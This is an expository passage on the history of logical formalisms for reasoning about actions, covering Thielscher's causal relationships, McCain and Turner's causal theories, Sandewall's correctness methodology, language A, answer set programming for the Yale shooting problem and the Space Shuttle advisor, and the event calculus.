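Thielscher's method applies indirect effects one at a time, using causal relationships such as "closing switch 1 causes the light to come on if switch 2 is closed". It first makes the direct change, even if the result violates a constraint, and then applies relationships until all the constraints hold. It keeps a list of the effects so far, and a relationship applies only if its cause is on the list.

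The list of effects matters when two switches are joined by a spring so that they cannot both be closed. If one is closed and someone closes the other, the first should open. But the intermediate state has both switches closed, whichever one the person moved, so only the list of effects shows which was closed first.

In Thielscher's method, people supply the constraints and state which fluents can influence which others. For each way a constraint can be violated, a procedure then generates the relationships that would repair the violation and that respect the stated influences. If a light is on exactly when two switches are closed, and the switches influence only the light, the procedure generates four relationships. It leaves out "closing switch 1 opens switch 2 if the light is off", which would be the same error as in the suitcase example. For the ten circuits with a shared switch, 40 relationships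 replace 2,048 rules.

There was an older and simpler remedy, which Lifschitz had used in 1990 for a light with two switches. It sorts fluents into basic ones, to which inertia applies, and derived ones, which follow from them. Thielscher argued that some fluents do not fit permanently into either class. His example was a circuit with a relay, an electromagnet that moves a switch. Slightly simplified, the circuit obeys these constraints:

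- The light is on exactly when switches 1 and 2 are closed.
- The relay is active exactly when switches 1 and 3 are closed.
- While the relay is active, switch 2 is open.

At the start, switch 1 is open and the other two are closed. When someone closes switch 1, the relay should become active and pull switch 2 open. But if all three switches count as basic, switch 3 might open by itself instead, because that also satisfies the constraints with one change to a basic fluent. Classing switch 2 as derived causes a problem in a different case. If switch 3 is open and someone closes switch 1, the light should come on, but switch 2 might open instead.

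Causal relationships give the right answer in both cases. They also allow outcomes that minimal change rules out. Suppose the circuit includes a detector that any flash of light sets off. If the light responds first, it comes on and sets off the detector before the relay opens switch 2 and the light goes out. If the relay responds first, the light never comes on. Both orders lead to states that satisfy the constraints, but the first state includes every change in the second plus the change in the detector. Thielscher accepts both, which seems right when the relay's speed is unspecified.

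McCain and Turner's test rejects the state in which the detector has gone off because it compares only the initial and final states. The light is off in both, so nothing explains why the detector went off. Thielscher proved that his method finds every next state that theirs does, so the two methods differ only in the extra states that his finds.

### Every fact needs a cause

In all these methods, inertia is part of the definition of the next state. In *Causal Theories of Action and Change*, McCain and Turner (1997) made it an ordinary causal law. They used causal theories to describe whole histories and assumed that every fact in a history has a cause. One tests a history by collecting the ψ of each law φ ⇒ ψ whose φ is true in it. The history is possible if it is the only one in which all the collected formulas are true.

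Adapted from McCain, with times in brackets, the main laws for the suitcase are

Lift2(t) ⇒ Up2(t+1)

Up1(t) ∧ Up2(t) ⇒ Open(t)

F(t) ∧ F(t+1) ⇒ F(t+1)

The last law is inertia, where F stands for any fluent or its negation. Under this law, a fluent whose value has stayed the same needs no further cause for that value, but the law does not require the value to stay the same. Facts about the starting state and about which actions occur get laws of the form F(0) ⇒ F(0), which in effect treat them as their own causes. These laws mark facts whose causes lie outside the theory.

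In the history where the suitcase opens, the lift explains latch 2, inertia explains latch 1, and the second law explains the lid. In the history where latch 1 drops, none of the collected formulas is about latch 1 at time 1. A history in which latch 1 stays up also satisfies those formulas, so the history in which it drops fails the test.

The same form of law can describe actions with uncertain outcomes. McCain describes a coin toss with two laws, Toss(t) ∧ Heads(t+1) ⇒ Heads(t+1) and its counterpart for ¬Heads. Whichever way the coin lands, the result counts as caused. A similar pair of laws would describe spinning the chamber in the Russian turkey puzzle.

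Causal theories can also describe changes that happen without an action. In a row of dominoes, each falling domino knocks over the next. McCain warns against writing this as "if a domino is down, the next one is down a moment later", because under that law nobody could stand the row up again starting from the far end. The cause has to be the fall, so the law's condition must be that the domino was up at one time and down at the next.

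These laws specify when a fact has a cause, but not what the cause is. Suppose one switch turns on lamps A and B together. Whenever A is on, something causes B to be on, so "A is on ⇒ B is on" is a true law in McCain's sense. But A being on doesn't explain why B is on. McCain considered such laws sufficient for prediction and planning, but not for finding causal explanations.

### Language models and indirect effects

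In *ActionReasoningBench*, Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can work out indirect effects. They described eight domains from planning competitions in plain English and asked about the state after 1, 10 or 19 actions. For a small part of the 3,498-question test set, they rewrote the descriptions so that some conditions change only indirectly. In the blocks world, for instance, a block is clear if nothing is on it, and stable if it is clear and on the table. Lifting a block off one that is on the table therefore makes the lower block clear, which makes it stable. Some chains of effects are four steps long.

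The scores on this part were as follows:

| Actions | GPT-4o, free answers | o1-preview, free answers | GPT-4o, true/false | o1-preview, true/false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| 10 | 0% | 23% | 57% | 79% |
| 19 | 0% | 8% | 57% | 71% |

GPT-4o had scored 67% to 88% on the same three kinds of free-answer question when given the original descriptions. Handa and colleagues read its new answers and found that it often left out the indirect conditions entirely, even though the descriptions explained them. They suspected it was recalling the published versions of the domains. Many questions ask for a complete list, so one omission can make an otherwise correct answer wrong.

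The samples are very small. o1-preview scored 18.4% overall on the free answers, and the published standard errors imply that this was seven correct answers out of 38. Both models are also two years old. Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably do much better. It kept track of blocks over hundreds of moves in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, although the description of each action in those tests listed all its effects. The benchmark also does not isolate the suitcase error. Handa and colleagues describe models leaving out effects or getting them wrong, which is different from inferring a cause backwards.

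### Do constraints need a direction?

The turkey example provides a good argument that the suitcase, relay and turkey problems are more than special cases that each need their own patch. The constraint is that Fred is never both dead and walking. If someone kills him while he is walking, he stops walking, but an attempt to make him walk while he is dead fails. Swapping "dead" and "walking" turns one problem into the other and leaves the constraint unchanged. Any method that considers only the constraint, the starting state and the direct effect must therefore treat the two problems alike and get at least one wrong. This is true in every logic, so the method needs further information.

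Causal laws also helped with puzzles that were not about indirect effects. Lifting one side of a full soup bowl spills the soup, but lifting both sides at once does not. Earlier formalisms made spilling an effect of each lift, so they needed a mechanism to cancel it when both lifts happened together. McCain instead wrote a static law that the soup spills if one side is up and the other is not, which made cancellation unnecessary. According to Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, researchers now generally accept that a logic should exclude changes that have no cause, rather than minimize change.

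Some constraints, however, have no fixed direction. When one end of a seesaw is up, the other is down, and pushing either end moves the other. McCain tried to describe this with four one-way laws, such as "A is down ⇒ B is up" and "B is up ⇒ A is down". He was using a later version of the fixpoint test, in which a law applies whenever its "if" part is true in the candidate state, even if nothing else explains that part. The seesaw could then tip without anyone touching it, because each end's new position explained the other's. A single law without a direction, stating that exactly one end is up, solved the problem.

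Other constraints do not describe causes. In an example from Lin and Reiter, an emperor decrees that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. Block 2 is yellow, and someone wants to paint block 1 yellow. Writing the decree as "it is always caused that the blocks are not both yellow" means that painting block 1 changes the colour of block 2. The decree should instead make the painting impossible, which McCain achieves with the law "both are yellow ⇒ False".

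Whoever writes the axioms therefore has to know whether a constraint works like a latch, a seesaw or a decree. Hanks and McDermott could object that this again lets people choose whichever law gives the answer they want. McCain replies that people should choose a law by asking whether it is true, before working out what follows from it. For example, anyone can see that being dead stops a turkey from walking, and that walking does not bring a dead turkey back to life.

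## From collections of puzzles to correctness theorems

By the late 1980s, the puzzles about nonmonotonic reasoning had become hard to keep track of, and in 1988 Lifschitz published a list of them as benchmark problems. It covers default reasoning, inheritance, actions, the uniqueness of names, and reasoning about one's own knowledge. Each entry gives a few assumptions in plain English and the conclusion a logic should yield. One of the easier entries concerns two heavy blocks, A and B. Heavy blocks are normally on the table and normally red. A is not on the table, and B is not red. The expected conclusion is that A is red and B is on the table.

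Some well-regarded logics fail even this test. Circumscription passes only if the rules about place and colour have separate abnormality predicates. With a single predicate, A is abnormal in general because it is not on the table, so nothing follows about its colour. Pearl's System Z also fails, for the same reason it cannot conclude that penguins have wings.

Sandewall's test suite is narrower, since all its stories are about actions. They are variations on the Yale shooting, the stolen car and similar plots, with chance, late observations, actions at unknown times and indirect effects added. A fixed list partly answers Hanks and McDermott's complaint about working backwards from the desired conclusion, because that conclusion is recorded before anyone picks a logic. But a perfect score doesn't show how the logic will handle a new story.

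### Sandewall's case against testing by example

Sandewall called this way of working the example-based method. In *Methodology of Research on Reasoning about Actions and Change* (1997), a discussion in the *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change*, he described it as treating logics like hypotheses in an empirical science. Researchers accept a logic until someone finds a counterexample, and then look for another that handles at least that example.

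He had two objections. The first was that the method cannot prove a theory correct, just as running a program on test cases cannot prove the program correct, especially if the cases are a few toy ones. The second was that the method never arrives at a settled theory. A physicist can check a hypothesis against measurements, but here the data are people's judgements about stories. These are fairly clear for simple stories, but in more complex ones, he wrote, one increasingly finds that "common sense is not held in common", so people will always be able to propose new counterexamples to any theory.

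The disagreements about George the marine chaplain and Albert in the restaurant support the second objection. The first objection is right that passing the puzzles does not show a logic to be correct, but it undervalues the failures. The Yale shooting story refuted a general claim about McCarthy's inertia axiom, and that claim would still be false however many other puzzles the axiom handled correctly.

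### Defining the right answer first

Sandewall's alternative, which he set out in his 1994 book *Features and Fluents*, is to define the right answers for a whole class of stories before testing any logic on them. In outline, the researcher should

1. choose some assumptions about what the world is like, for instance that nothing changes unless an action changes it, and leave other complications aside for now;
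2. define a language for describing scenarios, and a rule that assigns to each description its intended models, which are the histories it is meant to allow;
3. take a proposed logic and work out which models it selects;
4. prove for which descriptions the selected models are exactly the intended ones;
5. add a complication, such as simultaneous actions, and start again.

The class of descriptions found in step 4 is the logic's range of applicability.

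The intended models come from a game between an agent, which Sandewall called the ego, and the world. The ego starts an action. The world picks one of the courses of events that the action can produce in the current state and extends the history accordingly. Fluents that the action does not influence keep their values. Afterwards, one discards every history that conflicts with an observation.

In *The Features-and-Fluents Semantics for the Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher and Witkowski (2006) worked through a version of the Russian turkey puzzle in which the gun holds up to two shots. Loading fills the gun, and spinning either empties it or changes nothing. Firing a loaded gun uses up a shot and, one instant later, kills the turkey. The turkey is observed to be alive at the start and dead at the end, but the initial number of shots is unknown, so there are three possible starting states. In each,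 the gun holds two shots after the loading, and the spin then has two possible outcomes, which gives six histories. In three of them, the spin empties the gun and the turkey survives, which contradicts the observation. The other three are the intended models. They differ only in the number of shots before the loading, and in all of them the gun still holds two shots after the spin.

This procedure involves no minimization and no preference among models, so it can serve as an independent standard for logics that do use them.

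### A range of applicability, with a proof

Sandewall gave each assumption a letter and named classes of scenarios by combining the letters. Many of the puzzles can be sorted by the assumption they violate:

| Letter | Assumption | Story that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| K | what is known about the actions is accurate and complete | a car disappears, though no listed action could remove it |
| I | fluents keep their values unless an action changes them | paint dries by itself |
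| s | the initial state is completely known | someone fires a gun that may or may not be loaded |
| p | there are no observations after the initial state | the stolen car; the murder mystery |
| d | each action has only one possible outcome in a given state | the Russian turkey |

Another letter, A, means that an action's effects can depend on the state or on chance. K-IA is the broadest class that Sandewall studied in detail. Adding s, p and d gives the much smaller class Ksp-IAd. *The Event Calculus Assessed* (Brandano 2001) identifies this as the smallest class in the scheme that includes the Yale shooting problem.

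Within Ksp-IAd, chronological minimization is correct, provided that the actions happen at known times. To prove this, let H be the history in which every action has exactly its stated effects and nothing else changes. Any other history that satisfies the axioms must first differ from H at some instant. Up to that instant the two have gone through the same states, and the same actions are under way, so both must contain the changes that the axioms require then. H contains no other changes, so the other history must contain an extra one, and chronological minimization therefore ranks H above it.

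The proof also shows why each assumption is necessary. Without s, the two histories might differ from the start. Without p, a later observation might rule H out, as happens when the car turns out to be gone. Without d, the axioms would not determine which changes must occur, and the preference for late changes would keep the gun loaded through a spin. Kautz and the researchers at Stanford had found the stolen car and murder mystery problems one at a time over several years, and it was unclear how many more such failures there might be. The theorem guarantees that there are none within the class. *Reasoning about concurrent actions within features and fluents* later added simultaneous actions to Sandewall's framework and proved that two versions of chronological minimization select only intended models for certain classes of scenarios with such actions.

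Other logics have been proved correct for different classes of problems. Brandano proved that Shanahan's event calculus, a logic that reasons about events on a time line, is correct for all of Ksp-IA. This class allows chance, so the result covers the Russian turkey as well as the Yale shooting. Brandano pointed out that if the program that runs the logic is also correct, its user has a guarantee of correctness that ordinary software licences expressly exclude. The guarantee does not extend to the murder mystery, because Ksp-IA excludes later observations. Thielscher and Witkowski proved that the fluent calculus, which adds explicit states to the situation calculus, gives exactly the intended models for all of K-IA, so it handles every problem in Sandewall's test suite without the need to check each one.

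Karlsson's *Causal Links Planning and the Systematic Approach to Action and Change* also uses this approach to analyse two partial-order planners, one of which is Chapman's TWEAK.

### Complete theories and language A

Fangzhen Lin and Yoav Shoham had already proposed a formal standard in 1991, in a paper on "provably correct" theories of action. They called a theory of deterministic actions epistemologically complete if, given a full description of any starting state, it determines the value of every fluent after every action. The Yale story has three actions and two fluents, which give four possible states. A complete theory of it must therefore determine whether each fluent is true after each action in each state, a total of 24 values.

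Lin and Shoham first described a wide class of classical theories that meet this standard, with all the frame axioms written out. They then showed how to replace such a theory with a much shorter one that uses circumscription and has the same consequences. They were thus comparing the shorter theory with the long list of axioms that researchers had been trying to avoid writing. The standard tests whether a theory answers every question, not whether the answers are true, so a theory in which waiting unloads guns could be just as complete.

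Gelfond and Lifschitz (1993), in *Representing Action and Change by Logic Programs*, introduced a small language called A, in which one can describe a domain without choosing a logic at all. It was the first action language, a small formal language for describing actions, whose meaning is given by a diagram of states and transitions. A has two kinds of statement. One kind describes the effects of actions, and the other gives the value of a fluent initially or after a series of actions. For the Yale shooting, with a gun that firing empties, the description is

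Load **causes** Loaded

Shoot **causes** ¬Alive **if** Loaded

Shoot **causes** ¬Loaded

**initially** Alive

A state is a set of fluents, the ones that are true in it. To find the state that follows when action a occurs in state s, one collects the effects of a whose conditions hold in s. Let E⁺ be the fluents that these effects make true and E⁻ the fluents that they make false. The next state is

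(s ∪ E⁺) \ E⁻

In words, add E⁺ to the fluents already true and take away E⁻. If some fluent belongs to both sets, the description is contradictory. For the Yale story the diagram has four states:

| State | after Load | after Wait | after Shoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| alive, loaded | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, unloaded |
| alive, unloaded | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded | alive, unloaded |
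| dead, loaded | dead, loaded | dead, loaded | dead, unloaded |
| dead, unloaded | dead, loaded | dead, unloaded | dead, unloaded |

A model consists of this diagram and a starting state that agrees with the statements about values. There are two models here, because Fred is alive at the start and the gun may or may not be loaded. Loading leads from either starting state to "alive, loaded", waiting changes nothing, and shooting then leads to "dead, unloaded". The description therefore entails "¬Alive after Load; Wait; Shoot".

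The Stanford murder mystery adds the statement "¬Alive after Shoot; Wait". If the gun is unloaded at the start, Fred survives the shot and the wait, which contradicts this statement. The only remaining model is the one with a loaded gun, so the gun must have been loaded at the start.

This is the updating rule of STRIPS again, with conditional effects added, as in Pednault's ADL. Here, though, the starting state may be partly unknown, and later facts can narrow it down. As a solution to the frame problem it would be cheating, since inertia is part of the definition of the next state. But A was mainly used as a standard. Researchers translate descriptions in A into some logic and compare the conclusions. The translation is sound if everything that follows in the logic also follows in A, and complete if the converse holds.

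Gelfond and Lifschitz translated A into logic programs and proved that the translation was sound, though not complete, so the programs never give a wrong answer but sometimes give none. Antonis Kakas and Rob Miller proved a similar soundness result for Language E, a relative of A with an explicit time line. They summarize it in the Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence (ETAI, 1997). For example, if their program derives that a photograph exists at time 10, then the description of loading the camera and taking the picture entails it.

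Also in 1993, Kartha proved soundness and completeness for Pednault's formalism, Reiter's successor state axioms, and Baker's form of circumscription. The first two stay within classical logic, unlike the third. All three give the same answers to any question that A can express about any domain that A can describe, although their supporters had presented them as rival solutions to the frame problem. There was therefore no point in using another deterministic shooting story to choose between them.

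The counterexamples to Baker's method that Kartha published a year later do not conflict with the theorem, because the language A cannot describe a spin with two possible outcomes or an unexplained theft. If a car is parked initially and gone after a wait, and waiting has no effects, the description has no model.

Reiter conceded the value of this kind of work in the *NRAC Panel on Ontologies for Actions and Change* in 1997. He thought the right method was to define a class of structures first and then prove that the models of one's axioms are exactly those structures. He admitted that almost all his own past work on actions was instead "axiom-hacking", his term for writing down axioms that seem right. His group in Toronto had preferred to find out what an imperfect solution could be used for, such as programming robots.

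Sandewall liked A for the same reasons, but not the later language AR, whose definition of a model uses minimization. He thought the standard for assessing minimization "should not use such an obscure concept as minimization".

### What counts as a good theory?

A correctness theorem compares a logic with a set of intended models, but does not show that those models are the right ones to intend. This limitation became the main issue in a panel on theory evaluation that Morgenstern chaired at a workshop in 1997, and the discussion continued online until January 1998. She opened the panel by asking what makes a theory of action good, and referred in passing to "the miserable state of research" in the field.

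Hayes replied that researchers first had to say what they expected their logics to do. For 25 years they had appealed to a vague sense of what is reasonable. Linguists at least collect judgements about which sentences are grammatical, but nobody had hard data about common sense. He also doubted that one could test a logic by itself. When a formalization gives a strange answer, the axioms may be at fault, and a more ingenious person might have got the right answer from the same logic.

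Hayes thought researchers in the field kept repeating the same pattern. They start with a real problem and invent a formalism that turns out not to solve it, then study the formalism's failings until the work has lost all connection with the original problem. He complained that it had become almost impossible to publish an actual representation of some piece of knowledge, as opposed to theorems about ways of representing knowledge.

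Sandewall answered that his method had already dealt with the difficulty, because it tests logics against precisely defined models instead of common sense. He left it to psychologists to determine whether those models match what people would conclude. Hayes replied, "Yes, but to what end?" He argued that people have intuitions about tables, chairs and liquids, but not about inertia or ramification, and that until somebody finds out what the formalisms are supposed to capture, studying their properties is pure mathematics. He considered our intuitions about actions and states the only ultimate test.

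Sandewall said that only intuition could tell us whether the concept of a state is appropriate if the only goal were to model human thinking. But his own group was working on unmanned aircraft. Control engineers use the concept all the time, he said, and would be surprised to hear that they could judge it only by intuition.

Shanahan wanted to test a formalization differently, by building a robot that decides what to do by reasoning with its axioms. If the robot does what it is supposed to, that counts in favour of the formalization. He added that researchers could publish represented knowledge after all, since he had won a prize for a paper whose axioms relate a mobile robot's actions and sensors to its surroundings. Hayes admired this work but thought it made it even harder to tell what was to blame for a failure, because a robot's success also depends on its sensors and the rest of its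 design, and improving those may help more than changing the logic.

At the start of the panel, David Poole drew a distinction that explains much of this disagreement. Some researchers want a modelling language for people who already have a domain in mind and need a good way to write it down. Such a language can come with a manual, there are right and wrong ways to use it, and leaving something out may carry a meaning. Others want a store of common-sense facts from which a machine should draw whatever sensible conclusions it can, however the facts are written. Poole himself judged a formalism by whether it works on practical problems and whether he could teach it to cynical undergraduates "without squirming".

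The Yale shooting problem looks different under these two aims. A is a modelling language, so a description in it that lists no effects of waiting means that waiting has none. In a store of facts, the same omission may only mean that nobody has recorded the effects yet, which was Hayes's complaint about the puzzle. The theorems of Sandewall and Kartha are valuable for modelling, because an engineer who knows which assumptions hold can look up which logics are safe. They settle less for a store of facts, but even there Sandewall's method has an advantage over lists of stories, since it puts all the intuitions in the definition of the intended models, where a critic can attack them directly.

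Hector Geffner, who joined the online discussion in November 1997, thought that the most basic problems had been solved and that researchers should now package the results for outsiders.

### Morgenstern and Davis on toy problems

Morgenstern disagreed. Her 1996 paper, *The Problem with Solutions to the Frame Problem*, argued that virtually all research on the subject was, in the words of her own summary, "fundamentally flawed". Hudson (2001), in *Morgenstern*, quotes the paper's minimum requirements for a solution. It must work in a language that allows simultaneous actions, periods about which little is known, and loosely specified actions, such as going to a car rental office, picking up a Ford and a map, and driving to Buffalo. It must also leave room for a general theory of reasoning about time. The chronological repairs fail the second requirement because they cannot be combined with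 reasoning from later facts to earlier ones. Other things being equal, a more general solution is better.

By these requirements, the three formalisms proved to agree on every domain in A are all inadequate solutions, because A has neither simultaneous actions nor gaps in the story. Sandewall's answer, in effect, was that one has to begin somewhere. His procedure adds such complications one at a time, and he warned that researchers who tried to do everything at once would "just run around in circles". Later work supports him on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several adequate solutions to the technical frame problem now exist, even though a full solution has to cope with simultaneous actions, chance, continuous change and indirect effects.

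Morgenstern also asked why industry made so little use of nonmonotonic reasoning. She blamed researchers for concentrating on difficult toy problems instead of useful ones they could solve, and for neglecting efficiency. As a counterexample, she described a system she had built with Moninder Singh for a medical insurer, which answered questions about what a patient's policy covers. It used an inheritance network, like the ones for Clyde and Tweety, but with business rules attached to the classes. Puzzles like George's gave little indication of what such a system needed. The insurance work raised other problems, such as how whole formulas, and not just properties like colour, should pass from a class to its subclasses.

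Ernest Davis of New York University, who had been McDermott's student and Morgenstern's teacher, thought the puzzles were too small in a different way. In 1998 he described a gardener who ties a delicate plant to a stake. Anyone who understands this story can also say what would happen if the string were attached only to the stake, if the string were much too long, if the stake merely stood on the ground, or if the stake were itself made of string. A theory that gives the right answer for the original story but for none of its variants has captured very little. The Yale shooting problem, by contrast, has only two fluents with suggestive names and does not represent physical things such as string, metal or bullets.

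As a remedy, Hayes had proposed in 1978 to formalize all of everyday physics in one large theory. Davis could think of no more than a dozen researchers who had done anything like it. He also saw a problem in principle, since nobody can say exactly which beliefs belong to everyday physics. He proposed working instead on microworlds, each a simplified model of a narrow range of physical behaviour, such as rigid objects that move without overlapping. The researcher collects physically correct inferences about that behaviour that are obvious to almost everyone, builds the model, and shows that it supports many of them.

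His own example was a world in which blades cut solid objects. In the model, a blade destroys whatever material it passes through, and if what remains is no longer connected, the object becomes two or more new objects. The model covers slicing, stabbing, filing and carving, but it includes no forces, so it cannot explain why a knife has to be sharp.

Like Sandewall, Davis wanted researchers to define a model first and judge axioms against it. But Sandewall's classes group domains by abstract features, so a theorem about a class applies equally to guns, cars and ferries and includes no facts specific to any of them. A microworld does include such facts, but it covers only one kind of thing. In the same year, Lifschitz, Morgenstern and Shanahan tried a compromise in which each separately wrote a theory to justify the same everyday inference about cracking an egg into a bowl, hoping that comparing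 the three attempts would help with the next example.

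## Event calculus, action languages and answer set programming in use

While Morgenstern, Hayes and Davis argued about what a theory of action should cover, other researchers were building software that reasons about actions. Much of it uses the frame default, Reiter's 1980 rule that a fluent keeps its value if that is consistent with everything else. Lifschitz describes 1987 as a bad year for this default, when it was still untested and the Yale shooting problem had cast doubt on default logic as a whole.

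### The default that Hanks and McDermott did not test

Hanks and McDermott tested a default that minimizes abnormality, while the frame default lets one assume only that a true fluent remains true. Lifschitz therefore concludes that their argument did not show that the frame default is inadequate.

He is right about the argument, but the frame default also fails when combined with their way of describing effects. Suppose the frame default replaces McCarthy's inertia axiom, and the effect of shooting is the implication "if the gun is loaded in S2, Fred is not alive in S3". One extension is the expected one. In the other, the default applies to Alive at every step, so Fred is alive in S3. By contraposition, the gun is then not loaded in S2, which blocks the default for Loaded during the wait. These conclusions pass Reiter's test, so Fred still survives in one of the two extensions.

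Turner's one-way inference rules remove the second extension. In *Answer set programming and plan generation*, Lifschitz (2002) considers Reiter's approach completely satisfactory once the effects of actions are written as such rules.

The direction of the rules seems to matter more than the choice of default. *A Historical Account of My Early Research Interests* (2020) includes a logic program for the Yale story that keeps the inertia axiom with its abnormality condition. Krzysztof Apt and Marc Bezem showed that the victim's death follows from this program.

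### From Prolog to answer sets

In 1987 Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux noticed that Prolog rules containing negation resemble Reiter's defaults. Take the rule "p(c) if p(a) and not p(b)". Prolog accepts "not p(b)" when its attempt to prove p(b) fails, which is why programmers call this negation as failure. The rule corresponds to the default

p(a) : M¬p(b) / p(c)

Partial implementations of default logic already existed when Reiter published it, but according to Lifschitz nobody had thought to use Prolog as one.

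Prolog cannot handle every such program. Given "p if not q" and "q if not p", it tries to prove p by failing to prove q, and q by failing to prove p, until it runs out of memory. Gelfond and Lifschitz defined what a program like this means by adapting Reiter's test for extensions:

1. Guess a set X of facts.
2. Delete every rule with a condition "not L" where L is in X. Delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules.
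3. X is an answer set if it is the smallest set that satisfies the rules that are left.

For the guess {p}, the second rule disappears and the first becomes the fact p, so {p} is an answer set. By the same reasoning, {q} is also an answer set.

In answer set programming, the programmer writes rules whose answer sets are the solutions to a problem, and a solver finds them. The solver first replaces the variables with the names of particular objects and times, a step called grounding. It then searches with methods adapted from satisfiability solvers, which look for truth values that make a set of formulas true. Smodels and DLV were early answer set solvers, and clingo is a later one.

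### The Yale shooting as a program

In clingo's notation, the Yale story with a gun that firing empties looks like this:

```
time(0..2).
alive(0).   -loaded(0).
load(0).    wait(1).    shoot(2).

loaded(T+1)  :- load(T).
-alive(T+1)  :- shoot(T), loaded(T).
-loaded(T+1) :- shoot(T), loaded(T).

alive(T+1)   :- alive(T),   not -alive(T+1),  time(T).
-alive(T+1)  :- -alive(T),  not alive(T+1),   time(T).
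loaded(T+1)  :- loaded(T),  not -loaded(T+1), time(T).
-loaded(T+1) :- -loaded(T), not loaded(T+1),  time(T).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". A minus sign marks a fact as false, while "not" means that the fact is missing from the answer set. The second group of rules gives the effects of the actions. The last group is the frame default, written once for each value of each fluent. The program has one answer set:

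| Time | Fred | Gun | Source of the two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | alive | unloaded | given |
| 1 | alive | loaded | inertia; effect of loading |
| 2 | alive | loaded | inertia; inertia |
| 3 | dead | unloaded | effects of shooting |

The test rejects the rival history, in which the gun is unloaded at time 2 and Fred is alive at time 3. This guess contains -loaded(2), so step 2 deletes the rule that would keep the gun loaded. Some other rule must then produce -loaded(2), but none does. The effect rule for shooting does not apply because nobody fires at time 1, and the inertia rule for unloaded guns does not apply because the gun is loaded at time 1. In classical logic, Fred's survival would have supported -loaded(2) through the contrapositive of the rule about shooting, but an answer set program does not use the contrapositives of its rules.

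A logic program cannot express the effect as an ordinary implication. Lifschitz finds it paradoxical that this limitation helps, by ruling out the bad choice that default logic allows.

The inertia rules are still necessary. A sample program from New Mexico State University, *the Yale shooting problem*, contains an inertia rule that, according to a comment in the program, was missing from an earlier version. Without inertia, loading the gun at time 0 makes it loaded at time 1, but nothing establishes that it is loaded at time 2, so the shot has no effect. *Disjunctive Logic Programs with Inheritance* treats inertia as a general rule that the effects of actions override, much as the rule for penguins overrides the rule for birds.

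One-way rules might seem to make postdiction impossible, which is close to the objection that Vo and Foo raised against Turner's method. Answer set programs handle observations differently, with constraints, which are rules that only eliminate answer sets. For the Stanford murder mystery, one lets the gun be either loaded or unloaded at time 0, has someone fire then, and adds a wait. This gives two answer sets, and Fred dies in only one of them. The constraint

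```
:- not -alive(2).
```

rejects any answer set in which Fred is not dead at time 2. The gun is loaded in the one that remains.

Writing the observation as a fact, "-alive(2).", would be a mistake because it would override inertia, and the program would also accept the history in which Fred survives the shot and dies during the wait for no reason. However, constraints do not help with unexplained changes. If a gun is loaded before a wait and a constraint requires it to be unloaded afterwards, the program has no answer set until someone adds an event that could have unloaded it.

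### Planning and the Space Shuttle

The same kind of program can find plans. The programmer lets the solver choose any actions, describes their effects, and adds constraints that rule out histories that don't achieve the goal. Lifschitz (2002) wrote such a program for a blocks world in which a robot can move two blocks at once. Smodels took 0.34 seconds to find a plan of three time steps for a problem with six blocks.

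This program omits parts of the description that STRIPS requires. A rule that a block can be in only one place removes a moved block from its old position, so the programmer doesn't have to write a delete list. A constraint that two blocks cannot stand on the same block rules out moving both there, so no precondition has to forbid it.

The best-known early application was a program for the Space Shuttle, first described in *An A-Prolog Decision Support System for the Space Shuttle* (Nogueira, Balduccini and colleagues, 2001). The Shuttle's Reaction Control System (RCS) manoeuvred it in space. The RCS had 12 tanks, 44 jets, 66 valves and 33 switches, and could receive about 160 computer commands (Balduccini, Gelfond and Nogueira, *Answer Set Based Design of Knowledge Systems*). Before a manoeuvre, astronauts set the switches by following a sequence in a manual. If a part had failed, the sequence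 might not work, and flight controllers had to devise another one without causing dangerous side effects. They could not prepare for every combination of failures, because the switches alone have over eight billion combinations if each can either work or be stuck.

The program, which its builders called USA-Advisor and Lifschitz calls the RCS Advisor, could check a proposed sequence or search for one up to a given length. It used Smodels, with many rules of thumb to guide the search and improve the plans. One of its rules is a frame default that a wire keeps its signal at the next instant unless the program derives otherwise.

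Lifschitz explains why the builders did not use explanation closure. The one direct effect of flipping a switch is that the switch changes position. Everything else follows from rules about the machinery. A valve that works and is not stuck moves to match its switch. If there is then an open path from a properly pressurized helium tank to a propellant tank, and no path to a leak, the propellant tank has the right pressure too. A jet is ready to fire when fuel and oxidizer reach it at the right pressure. A closure axiom for "this jet is ready" would have to list every switch and command that could complete such a path, along with the state of every other part on it. Adding a valve would mean rewriting the axioms for everything downstream, whereas with the frame default one adds a rule for the valve.

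United Space Alliance, the company that managed the RCS, funded part of the research. Nogueira (2005), in *Building knowledge systems in A-Prolog*, reports that the project succeeded and that the company had taken over the program. Its programmers were also modelling other Shuttle systems and building an interface for flight controllers. The handover is weaker evidence of the program's value than a record of manoeuvres planned with it would be, but the RCS was a real machine with far more parts than any of the puzzles.

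### The event calculus

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot published the event calculus in 1986, the same year as the Yale shooting problem. They designed it as a logic programming method for representing events, especially in databases. Shanahan later rewrote it in classical logic with circumscription. His simplest version uses these conditions:

- Initiates(a, f, t): action a at time t makes fluent f start to hold.
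- Terminates(a, f, t): action a at time t makes f stop holding.
- Clipped(t₁, f, t₂): something terminates f between t₁ and t₂.

The central axiom is

Happens(a, t₁) ∧ Initiates(a, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) → HoldsAt(f, t₂)

A fluent holds if an earlier event initiated it and nothing has terminated it since. By another axiom, a fluent that holds at the start still holds later if nothing has terminated it.

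In Shanahan's version of the Yale story, someone loads the gun at time 1, sneezes at time 2 and fires at time 3. Loading initiates Loaded, and firing initiates Dead if the gun is loaded. The only event between times 1 and 3 is the sneeze, which terminates nothing, so Loaded still holds at time 3 and the victim is dead at time 4.

The proof requires knowing that sneezing terminates nothing. Shanahan establishes this by minimizing the effects of actions separately from the events in the story. In Hanks and McDermott's theory, an exception during the wait could prevent one at the shot, because both were minimized together. In Shanahan's, the list of effects comes from the general rules alone. Sneezing is not on that list, and giving it an effect would add an entry without removing one anywhere else.

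Shanahan handled the Russian turkey puzzle by adding a condition called Releases, which is related to Sandewall's occlusion. Spinning the chamber releases Loaded, so the turkey may or may not survive the shot. He noted that this description is flawed, because it also allows the gun to switch between loaded and unloaded many times before the shot, and that a better one was possible.

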